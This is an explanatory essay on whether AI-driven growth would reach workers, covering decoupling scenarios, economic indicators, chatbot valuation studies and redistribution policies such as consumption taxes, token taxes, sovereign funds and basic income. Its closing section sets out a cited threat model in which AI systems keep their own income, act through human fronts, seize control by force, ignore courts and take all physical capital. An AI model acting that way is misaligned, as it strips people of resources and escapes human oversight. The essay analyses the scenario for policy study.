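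Higher prices for housing and energy could cancel the rise in pay. Workers in the table earn 42 per cent more than at the start, after adjusting for the prices of everything the economy produces. If they spend 40 per cent of their budget on housing and energy, and those prices double while others stay the same, their cost of living rises by 40 per cent. Tenants would then be hardly better off after twenty years of rapid growth. People who own their homes would avoid much of the increase.

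Under absolute decoupling, total pay falls by 15 per cent, or about 0.8 per cent a year. Every worker might earn 15 per cent less, or pay per worker might hold steady while 15 per cent of jobs disappear. Barr describes a "jobless boom" in which the remaining work is mostly in a few manual or highly skilled trades and in jobs where customers want a person. House prices could fall in suburbs full of laid-off office workers and rise where the owners of AI live. Energy would stay expensive as long as demand from data centres grew faster than supply.

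National statistics could look healthy on this path. Household consumption more than doubles because owners spend more, while the part funded by pay falls from 48 to 41. Tax receipts also more than double, rising by 29, so the government could replace the 8 of lost pay. But if the owners' income escaped tax completely, receipts would fall from 23 to 13.5 while more people needed help.

The paths would be hard to tell apart in the early years. If growth were steady, pay after five years would be 59 under shared growth and 58 under relative decoupling. Absolute decoupling could even begin with rising pay, as it does in Korinek and Suh's model.

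### When output goes into more machines

Output could also keep growing while most of it went into building and replacing machines. Imagine an economy that produces 100, of which households and the government consume 80 and firms invest 20. Output then triples to 300, but 200 goes to replacing worn-out or obsolete chips and robots and 40 to adding more of them. That leaves 60 for households and the government to consume, a quarter less than before. Electricians and construction crews would have plenty of work, while clinics and shops would struggle to get staff and power.

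*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gives a milder example. When its measure of automation rises from zero to 0.25, the share of output spent on replacing machines rises from 11 to 22 per cent, and consumption falls by 26 per cent. Output also falls, by 12 per cent, so the model shows resources moving from consumption to machines, but not growth that fails to benefit people.

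Economists normally treat people as consumers and machines as objects of investment. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, drops that distinction and argues that an economy of only machines is feasible. The machines would consume chips and electricity as people consume food and housing. A real economy could move partway there without AI systems owning anything, for example if rival governments kept building data centres for military reasons.

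A related idea, "Ghost GDP", became popular in February 2026 through an essay by the analysis firm Citrini Research that imagined a crisis in 2028. The term describes output that "never circulates through the real economy" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that profits do circulate, because firms and owners reinvest them, distribute them, pay tax on them or spend them (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citadel is right about the accounting, but reinvested profits could pay for machines that build more machines, so the reply does not rule out an economy that grows without serving most people.

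### Telling the paths apart

No single statistic would separate these outcomes, but six together could:

| Measurement | Shared growth | Relative decoupling | Absolute decoupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median real pay | Rises with output | Rises more slowly than output | Falls |
| Household consumption as a share of output | Steady | Falls | Falls further |
| Employment by age | Young people's jobs recover | Young people struggle to find work | Experienced workers lose jobs too |
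| Capital income of the bottom half | Adds to rising pay | Decides whether households keep up with growth | Decides whether households get poorer |
| Prices of housing and energy | Rise in line with pay | May rise faster than pay | May rise while pay falls |
| Tax mix | Steady | Shifts from pay to capital | Shifts further |

Median real pay is the most direct guide to what a typical worker can buy, but it also falls in recessions and when prices jump before wages catch up. In the example of absolute decoupling, pay falls by only 0.8 per cent a year, and one winter of expensive gas could cause a larger fall. Several years of falling pay and rising output would be much stronger evidence of decoupling than a single year. Like average pay, the median can rise simply because low-paid people lose their jobs.

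Household consumption would fall as a share of output if machines were absorbing more of what the economy produces, but an ordinary investment boom has the same effect. Barr compares the present boom with American railways in the late nineteenth century and fibre-optic networks in the early 2000s, when companies built more than customers needed and many went bankrupt. He cites an estimate that AI investment will require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. If demand fell short again, investment would collapse and the consumption share would recover. If AI succeeded, the measure to watch would be consumption per person once the data centres were running.

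Employment by age matters because AI seems to have affected the hiring of young people first. But firms also stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone in a normal downturn, and young people may be staying longer at university. Among older people, employment can fall because a large generation is retiring. These explanations don't work as well for people aged 35 to 50, so a lasting fall in their employment while the economy grows would be more worrying.

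The bottom half's capital income shows whether ownership is making up for weak pay, but it is so small that ordinary changes in interest rates can distort it. A family with $5,000 in a savings account earns $200 a year at 4 per cent and $100 at 2 per cent, so a rate cut unrelated to AI could halve its capital income. Rising house prices can have the opposite effect and make homeowners look better off, although they cannot spend the gain unless they sell or borrow.

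Housing and energy can become expensive because AI companies compete for land and power, but also because of wars, planning rules or bad weather. The cause may still be disputed long afterwards. Some historians blame Britain's stagnant wages on bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and tariffs on imported grain, while Allen thinks a shortage of capital explains them better. Researchers today could look for AI's effect by comparing electricity prices in regions that have many data centres with prices elsewhere.

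A cut in payroll tax or a stock-market boom would reduce the share of tax revenue that comes from pay, even if AI had no effect. Generous deductions for investment can hide a real shift towards profits, because companies pay less tax while they are investing. Recalculating revenue at constant tax rates would remove most of the effect of new laws, but not the effect of a stock-market boom.

*GAGI* (2026) instead proposes a single early-warning index that adjusts GDP per person for inequality. Governments could calculate it from public data, and it could reveal record growth that did not benefit most households. It would not show whether the cause was falling pay, concentrated ownership or something that began before AI. According to Lichtenberg, for instance, Allen thinks a new Engels' pause began in Britain and America in the early 1970s. If so, some of these warning signs appeared half a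 century before ChatGPT, and only a change in their pace would point to AI.

### Free services and the limits of GDP

GDP and pay both leave out much of the benefit of free services. Suppose a family that used to pay an adviser $200 to prepare its tax return now uses a free chatbot and spends the money on a night in a hotel. The hotel gains the $200 of business that the adviser lost, so GDP is the same as before. The family's income is also the same, but it now gets a night away as well as the tax return.

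In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this benefit. In March 2026 they offered about 1,900 American users a hypothetical payment, chosen at random between $1 and $500, to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The answers implied an average value of $124.50 a month, or $172 billion a year across 115 million users. That is about half a per cent of American GDP and far more than the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for such tools in 2025. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* presents a July update that puts the total at $183 billion, with more users but a slightly lower value per user.

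The median user valued chatbots at about $11 a month, or $140 a year, much less than the average. By comparison, someone earning $50,000 a year would lose $7,500 to a 15 per cent pay cut. At those 2026 values, chatbots would not come close to compensating most workers for absolute decoupling. Free medical or legal help could do much more if it replaced thousands of dollars of spending, but people would still need income for rent.

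These estimates could be too low, since about 12 per cent of respondents refused even $500 and Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted no value above that amount. They could also be too high, since nobody actually had to give anything up. Some people may want AI mainly because their colleagues or classmates have it, and that part of its value would disappear if everyone gave it up together. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds that such surveys take people's preferences as given, even if a product has manipulated them.

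Better measurement of AI could also widen the apparent gap between economic output and how well people live. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates American AI production after adjusting for quality. Spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, but the paper finds that quality-adjusted output grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year, which implies that the price of a given amount of AI fell by about nine tenths annually. If an industry like that made up 1 per cent of GDP and sold everything to final users, it would add roughly 10 percentage points to a year's measured growth under the formula American statisticians use, but most people's lives would not improve nearly that much.

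Welfare can fall while output grows, or rise while output shrinks, as Imas points out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*. GDP excludes unpaid care for children, for example, and includes the cost of cleaning up after disasters. Wage statistics also leave out things that matter to workers. O'Connor cites the historian E. P. Thompson's observation that some of the bitterest conflicts of the Industrial Revolution were over health, working hours, child labour, security and independence. If software began to set the pace of a clerk's work and monitor every break, the job could become much worse without any change in pay or GDP.

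## Which policies could keep the gains reaching people?

Governments could pass the gains from AI on to people by taxing whoever receives those gains, by owning part of the industry for the public, or by giving people shares of their own. All three can work while people own the machines and governments can tax those owners. Policies that try to keep wages high would work best early on, because they lose their effect as labour loses its value. None of these policies would be enough if AI systems began to keep the income they earn.

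### Replacing taxes on wages

Higher taxes on wages could not make up for a very large fall in labour's share. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, derive the most that such taxes can raise:

maximum revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + e × s)

Here s is labour's share, and e measures how much less people work when their take-home pay falls. Suppose e is 0.5, so people work about 5 per cent less when their take-home pay is cut by 10 per cent. With labour's share at 55 per cent, taxes on wages could in principle raise up to 43 per cent of output. American taxes of all kinds raise about 25 per cent. If labour's share fell below 29 per cent, no tax rate on wages could raise 25 per cent of output.

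A tax on capital income is the obvious replacement for lost wage-tax revenue. Suppose an economy produces 100. Workers earn 55, owners earn 20, and depreciation and production taxes account for the other 25. The government takes 30 per cent of pay and 15 per cent of capital income, which raises 19.5. If labour's share then falls to 40 per cent, wage-tax revenue drops by 4.5. To keep total revenue the same, the government has to raise 7.5 from capital income instead of 3.

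| | Wage tax | Capital income within reach of the tax | Capital tax needed | Tax rate on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 16.5 | 20 | 3 | 15% |
| Owners receive all of the lost pay | 12 | 35 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Half of the lost pay goes on depreciation | 12 | 27.5 | 7.5 | 27% |
| The same, and a third of capital income escapes abroad | 12 | 18.3 | 7.5 | 41% |

The third row matters because AI chips lose their value quickly. Growth would make the problem easier. If output rose to 120 while labour's share fell to 40 per cent, and owners again received all of the share that labour lost, a rate of 12 per cent would keep revenue at 19.5. Raising revenue in proportion to output would still take a rate of 21 per cent.

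High tax rates discourage investment. An investor who wants 5 per cent a year after tax needs a project that earns 5.9 per cent before tax when the rate is 15 per cent, and 8.5 per cent when it is 41 per cent. Projects that earn between 5.9 and 8.5 per cent would no longer go ahead at the higher rate. As long as machines make workers more productive, workers would bear part of that loss through lower pay.

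Korinek and Lockwood therefore distinguish the normal return, which is the minimum investors need to invest, from rents, which are any return above that. A tax on rents raises money without discouraging investment. Corporate taxes already come close to sparing the normal return, because companies can deduct depreciation and interest. With generous deductions, the tax on a debt-financed investment can even be negative.

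Other taxes have different effects and different loopholes:

| Tax on | Effect on investment | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Fewer projects are worth funding | Move profits abroad, or borrow and deduct the interest |
| Consumption | Little, if the rate stays constant | Spend abroad, or buy things through a company |
| Chips or robots | Fewer data centres and robots | Build them in another country |
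| AI services for consumers | Little | Run a free model at home |
| Land | None, if the tax leaves out buildings | Dispute what the land is worth |

### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood favour taxes on consumption for as long as people do most of the consuming. Someone with $100 can spend it now, or invest it at 10 per cent and spend $110 next year. With a 25 per cent sales tax, they can buy $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, so waiting still earns them 10 per cent. A 25 per cent tax on capital income would cut that return to 7.5 per cent.

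They calculate that a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could replace all American taxes. By their equations, that would be equivalent to a 27 per cent tax on wages plus a one-off 27 per cent levy on existing wealth. The levy makes the tax efficient because nobody can undo past saving to avoid it. It also makes the tax unfair to some people, such as pensioners who paid income tax on their earnings and would pay tax again when spending their savings.

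Poor households spend more of their income than rich ones, so a consumption tax by itself takes a larger share of their income. Equal payments to everyone can reverse this. If one household spends $20,000 a year and another spends $200,000, a 25 per cent tax collects $5,000 from the first and $50,000 from the second. Dividing the $55,000 equally gives each household $27,500, so the poorer one gains $22,500 after tax.

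Very high rates would encourage people to evade the tax or do more for themselves, for example by washing dishes by hand instead of buying a dishwasher. Owners who reinvest nearly everything would also pay little tax for decades.

### Taxing chips, robots and tokens

A tax on chips or robots is a tax on capital, so Korinek and Lockwood consider it a second choice while people are still the main consumers. It would also be hard to administer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes doubts about whether officials could define robots for tax purposes. They would have to decide, for example, whether a self-service checkout or a combine harvester counts.

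Another idea is to tax tokens, the fragments of text that AI models read and write. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges researchers in technical AI governance to prioritize such taxes. Korinek and Lockwood would apply them only to consumers, because taxing businesses' use of AI can make production wasteful. Suppose a law firm can pay a paralegal $300 to draft a contract or use AI for $280. A 10 per cent tax would raise the cost of AI to $308, so the firm would choose the paralegal, even though AI is $20 cheaper before tax.

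Exempting businesses would leave very little to tax now. Consumers worldwide paid an estimated $14.2 billion for generative AI tools in 2025. A 50 per cent tax would have raised about $7 billion even if it had not reduced sales, while the American federal government alone collected over $5 trillion.

### Land, energy and permits

Land is the classic example of something governments can tax without reducing its supply. If a plot earns its owner $100,000 a year in rent and the government takes $60,000, the owner will still rent it out, because $40,000 is better than nothing. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that radio spectrum, satellite orbits and datasets that nobody can copy may become similar sources of revenue. But owners of natural resources receive less than 5 per cent of income, so taxing away four fifths of that would raise at most 4 per cent of GDP.

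Taxing monopoly profits could raise more revenue, but these profits are hard to distinguish from rewards for risk. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI start-ups, nine fail and one becomes worth $15 billion. The winner's $14 billion gain looks like excess profit, but if the government took half of it, the investors would get back only $8 billion of the $10 billion they had put in. Refunding part of the losses on the failed start-ups would solve this, but Korinek and Lockwood consider that difficult in practice.

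Electricity is easier to measure than profit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) points out that an energy tax could use existing meters. The tax would encourage more efficient chips, but households would also pay it unless they were exempt.

Growiec and colleagues also discuss *Plan A*, a 2026 proposal by Larsen and other researchers at the AI Futures Project. Countries would agree to cap their total production of robots and compute, keep AI-run industry inside special zones and auction permits to build. The auction revenue would go to the public as a "Citizen's Dividend". If a robot costs $50,000 to build and is worth $80,000 to its owner, companies would bid up to $30,000 for a permit. The government would collect the extra value, and builders would still earn a normal return. Companies would find it harder to avoid paying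 for a permit than to hide profits later, because they have to buy the permit before they build. The plan would slow growth, and it depends on every major country enforcing the cap.

### Public investment funds

A government can also own part of the economy and spend the returns. Alaska and Norway have done this with oil money for decades.

Alaskan voters created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026), the fund held $91.9 billion at the end of June 2026. That is about $124,000 for each resident. The state constitution protects the principal, but the legislature can spend the earnings. The legislature drew $3.8 billion in the latest fiscal year for dividends and public services.

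The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division announced in *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) that the 2026 dividend is $1,200, including $200 of energy relief. Sabbatini, of the *Juneau Independent*, reports that the legislature approved the extra $200 after the Iran war pushed up oil prices and the state's revenue. More than 600,000 people were due to receive the money. The basic $1,000 matched the previous year's payment, which was the lowest, adjusted for inflation, since dividends began in 1982.

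Politics explains much of that. Fortune (2025) reports that the old formula would have paid each Alaskan about $3,800 in 2025, but the state paid $1,000. At $1,000 each, dividends use about a sixth of a $3.8 billion draw from the fund, leaving most of it for public services. Alaskans may get good value from those services, but they do not have a secure claim on the fund's income. If the state had paid out the whole draw equally, each resident would have received about $5,100, far less than a salary.

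Norway's fund is much larger. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is roughly $2.5 trillion, or $440,000 for each resident. Shares made up 72 per cent of the fund in mid-2026, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments*. Because so much of it is in shares, the fund's income is uncertain. It lost $31 billion in the third quarter, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026).

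Norway's fund helps pay for the government's budget and does not pay residents a dividend. Under a guideline, the government should withdraw about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year on average, which at its current size is about $13,000 per resident. An American fund would need about $136 trillion, roughly four times the country's annual output, to provide $12,000 per resident at the same rate. But if AI multiplied the value of companies, a fund that had invested in them early could reach that size with a much smaller share of national wealth.

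Alaska and Norway built their public investment funds with oil money. A government without such a windfall would have to buy shares or take them. Share prices already include what investors expect AI to earn, so a government that borrowed at 4 per cent to buy shares would gain only if they returned more than 4 per cent. Korinek and Lockwood see such a fund mainly as insurance. It would do best if AI succeeded, which is also when revenue from wage taxes would fall most.

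Taking shares would be cheaper for the public than buying them. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a proposal by Bearer-Friend and Polcz for taxes that AI companies would pay in equity. A company with 90 million shares might issue another 10 million to a public fund, which would then own a tenth of the company. The company would need no cash to pay the tax, but existing shareholders' stakes would shrink by a tenth. A surprise levy cannot discourage past investment, but it looks like expropriation, and investors may expect another one.

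### Giving everyone capital

Under universal basic capital, people would themselves own shares of AI companies or have a right to part of the income from capital. Growiec and colleagues argue that nobody should be able to sell or accumulate these holdings, because otherwise ownership would become concentrated again. The drawback is that someone could not sell their holdings to pay for an operation, but the rule would also stop a family from selling its only lasting source of income in a bad year.

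The United States has a small scheme of this kind. Under a law of July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and the accounts could take contributions from July 2026. If the investments grow by 5 per cent a year after inflation, the $1,000 becomes about $2,400 by the time the child is 18. That is less than a month's pay for most people, though larger grants could make a difference.

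AI companies could also promise in advance to share exceptional profits, an arrangement known as a windfall clause. Companies give up little by making this promise while the profits are hypothetical. If the profits materialized, shareholders would have a strong reason to challenge the promise, so its value would depend on whether a court could enforce it.

### Three years of $1,000 a month

Cash payments can reach people quickly, regardless of what they own. The best American evidence on a large monthly payment comes from *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI provided $24 million of the nearly $40 million that participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, believes some form of basic income may be necessary as AI replaces workers.

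Two charities gave 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 people, assigned at random to a comparison group, received $50 a month. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had low or modest incomes. Their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so the larger payment raised household income by 40 per cent.

Recipients worked one to two fewer hours a week than the other group, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The share of recipients who were working or looking for work was 4.1 percentage points lower, and their annual income, excluding the payments, was about $1,800 lower. For each dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

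Recipients used the extra time mostly for leisure. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of people's jobs and no significant effect on degrees completed. Recipients took more interest in starting a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. They reported greater well-being in the first year, but not in the second or third.

These results will disappoint anyone who hoped the money would lead to better careers, but recipients could still buy more and work less, which are benefits in themselves. The fall in work would also matter less in an economy where machines could do the same jobs. Korinek and Lockwood cite research concluding that governments should then tie payments to work only if work has benefits that people overlook, such as social contact, political stability or daily structure.

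The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared employment in Alaska with a weighted average of states that had resembled it before it began paying dividends to residents. They found that the dividends had no effect on total employment, though part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. One possible reason total employment didn't fall is that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any reduction in work.

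Neither example shows what life without wages would be like. In the trial, recipients knew the payments would end and they would need a job afterwards. There were too few of them to affect rents or wages in Dallas or Chicago, and nobody's taxes rose to fund the payments. Alaska's dividend is permanent and goes to nearly everyone, but it was only $1,606 in 2019. In both cases, most people still had jobs, so recipients had friends who worked and employers who needed them.

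Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, roughly three fifths of federal revenue in 2025. People without wages would also have little protection if a government reduced the payment. Alaska's legislature paid far less than the old formula required even though the recipients were voters, most of whom had other income.

### AI that makes workers more valuable

Some economists would rather keep wages high than replace them. In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that AI could give people new tasks and help them with difficult ones, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault as an electrician or providing more kinds of treatment as a nurse. They think firms automate too much, partly because American taxes favour machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the US taxed labour at over 25 per cent and equipment and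 software at about 5 per cent.

Suppose a worker would do a job for $75 after tax, while a machine's owner would need $80. If taxes raise the employer's cost to $100 for the worker and $84 for the machine, the employer will automate, even though the worker would be cheaper without the taxes. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose that the government tax workers and machines at equal rates, fund research into tools that complement people, and build its own expertise so that it can choose such tools for schools and health care.

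Korinek and Lockwood describe work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz arguing that if redistribution is costly, it can be worth taxing technology that replaces workers even when this makes production less efficient. This conflicts with the earlier advice to exempt businesses from token taxes. The tax that led the law firm to keep its paralegal was a wasteful way to raise money, but it protected a job. Governments would have to choose between raising money efficiently and protecting jobs, or find other ways to help the paralegal.

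*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) presents a model in which taxing AI becomes worthwhile once AI has made office work so much less attractive that people start to consider switching to manual jobs. The paper adds that this could soon happen.

There are good reasons to doubt that governments could steer AI well. A diagnostic tool might let nurses do more while reducing demand for doctors, and officials would have to predict which effect would be larger before companies built the tool. Firms could also develop labour-saving tools in another country. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge that even a well-designed policy would stop working once AI had made labour nearly worthless. After that, they see more value in steering technology towards making the things people need cheaper.

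### Competition and access

Antitrust policy can move gains from owners to customers, because competing companies have to pass on more of their savings as lower prices. Governments could block mergers between major developers or stop a chip maker from favouring its own AI business.

Access rules would leave a dominant company intact but require it to supply its rivals on fair terms. This could help if one company controlled a chip design or a model that every competitor needed. If regulators set the price too low, companies would have less reason to pay to develop the next model, and if they set it too high, the rule would achieve nothing.

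The lower prices that competition brings do not help people who have nothing to spend. A law firm that uses AI may charge its clients less, but the paralegal who used to draft the contracts has lost the income from that work. Investors also still earn the normal return on their capital, however large a share of income that return becomes. And where competition has turned monopoly profits into lower prices, the government can no longer tax those profits.

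### Redistribution while people own AI

Growiec and colleagues compare these policies in a model where production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and instructions, which people or AI can provide. Once AI can provide the instructions without people, they become plentiful and physical capital becomes scarce. The share of income going to physical capital then approaches 100 per cent, so lasting redistribution has to target the owners of that capital or their income from it.

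Suppose one household receives 190 from its machines and another receives 10. A 50 per cent tax collects 100, and dividing it equally leaves the first household with 145 and the second with 55. If the government instead spread ownership of half the machines equally, each household would have the same income as under the tax.

The policies differ in who controls the machines afterwards. After the tax, the first household still owns 95 per cent of them and can move them abroad or campaign for smaller payments. When ownership changes, the second household has a claim that grows with the economy. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect universal basic capital to last longer than tax-funded payments, though they call this speculation. A government that can cut a payment might also be able to seize shares, so the advantage depends on how well the law protects small owners.

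They find that payments funded by a token tax would do the least in the long run, because the share of income going to AI software falls towards zero. This conclusion applies to a tax on what software alone earns. The price of a real AI service also includes the cost of running chips, which was about 56 cents of each dollar that Anthropic's customers paid in the second quarter of 2026. A tax on the whole price would therefore also reach some hardware income.

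The model shows which taxes could reduce inequality, but not how much they would lower output. It makes few assumptions about people's preferences or the structure of markets, and it assumes that savers keep investing enough. Korinek and Lockwood study the effects on output more closely, which is why they prefer consumption taxes at this stage. The two papers are compatible if owners eventually spend their income. If owners keep reinvesting it, a tax on capital reaches money that a consumption tax would miss.

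### If AI systems keep the proceeds

Redistribution could fail completely if AI systems kept their own income. Growiec and colleagues suggest several ways this might happen. Managers might let AI systems control more money because it raises profits, or the law might let AI systems make contracts for their parent companies. They might also act through human fronts or take control by force.

In the example, the two households had 200 between them, or 100 each if they shared it equally. Suppose income from machines then grows tenfold to 2,000, but AI systems keep 95 per cent and reinvest it in more chips and robots. That leaves 100 for people, so even equal sharing gives each household only 50, half as much as before. Inequality between the households could be zero, so an inequality statistic that covers only people would not show this loss.

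In Growiec and colleagues' equations, this has the same effect on a country's residents as foreign ownership. In either case, taxing machines before the income leaves would help, if someone could collect the tax. Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI system that owns all capital and spends part of its output on its own goals. A consumption tax would then raise nothing, because people would have no income to spend. The government would have to take part of the capital each year, choosing how much to take and how much to leave to grow.

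In Korinek and Lockwood's simplest case, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. Suppose AI capital of 100 grows to 120 in a year, after the AI system's own spending. A 4 per cent tax gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to grow. An 11 per cent tax, which Korinek and Lockwood find best if people are less willing to postpone consumption, gives people 13.2 and leaves 106.8. The lower tax provides more each year only after 14 years.

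This calculation assumes that the AI system pays its taxes. A company that refuses to pay today faces courts and police, but an AI system that controlled most of the economy might ignore both. If it respected human property, people might keep a small economy of their own beside a much larger one that grew without them. Growiec and colleagues warn that the two could conflict over land, energy and minerals. A sufficiently capable AI system might then take all physical capital and set people's incomes at any level, "potentially at zero".
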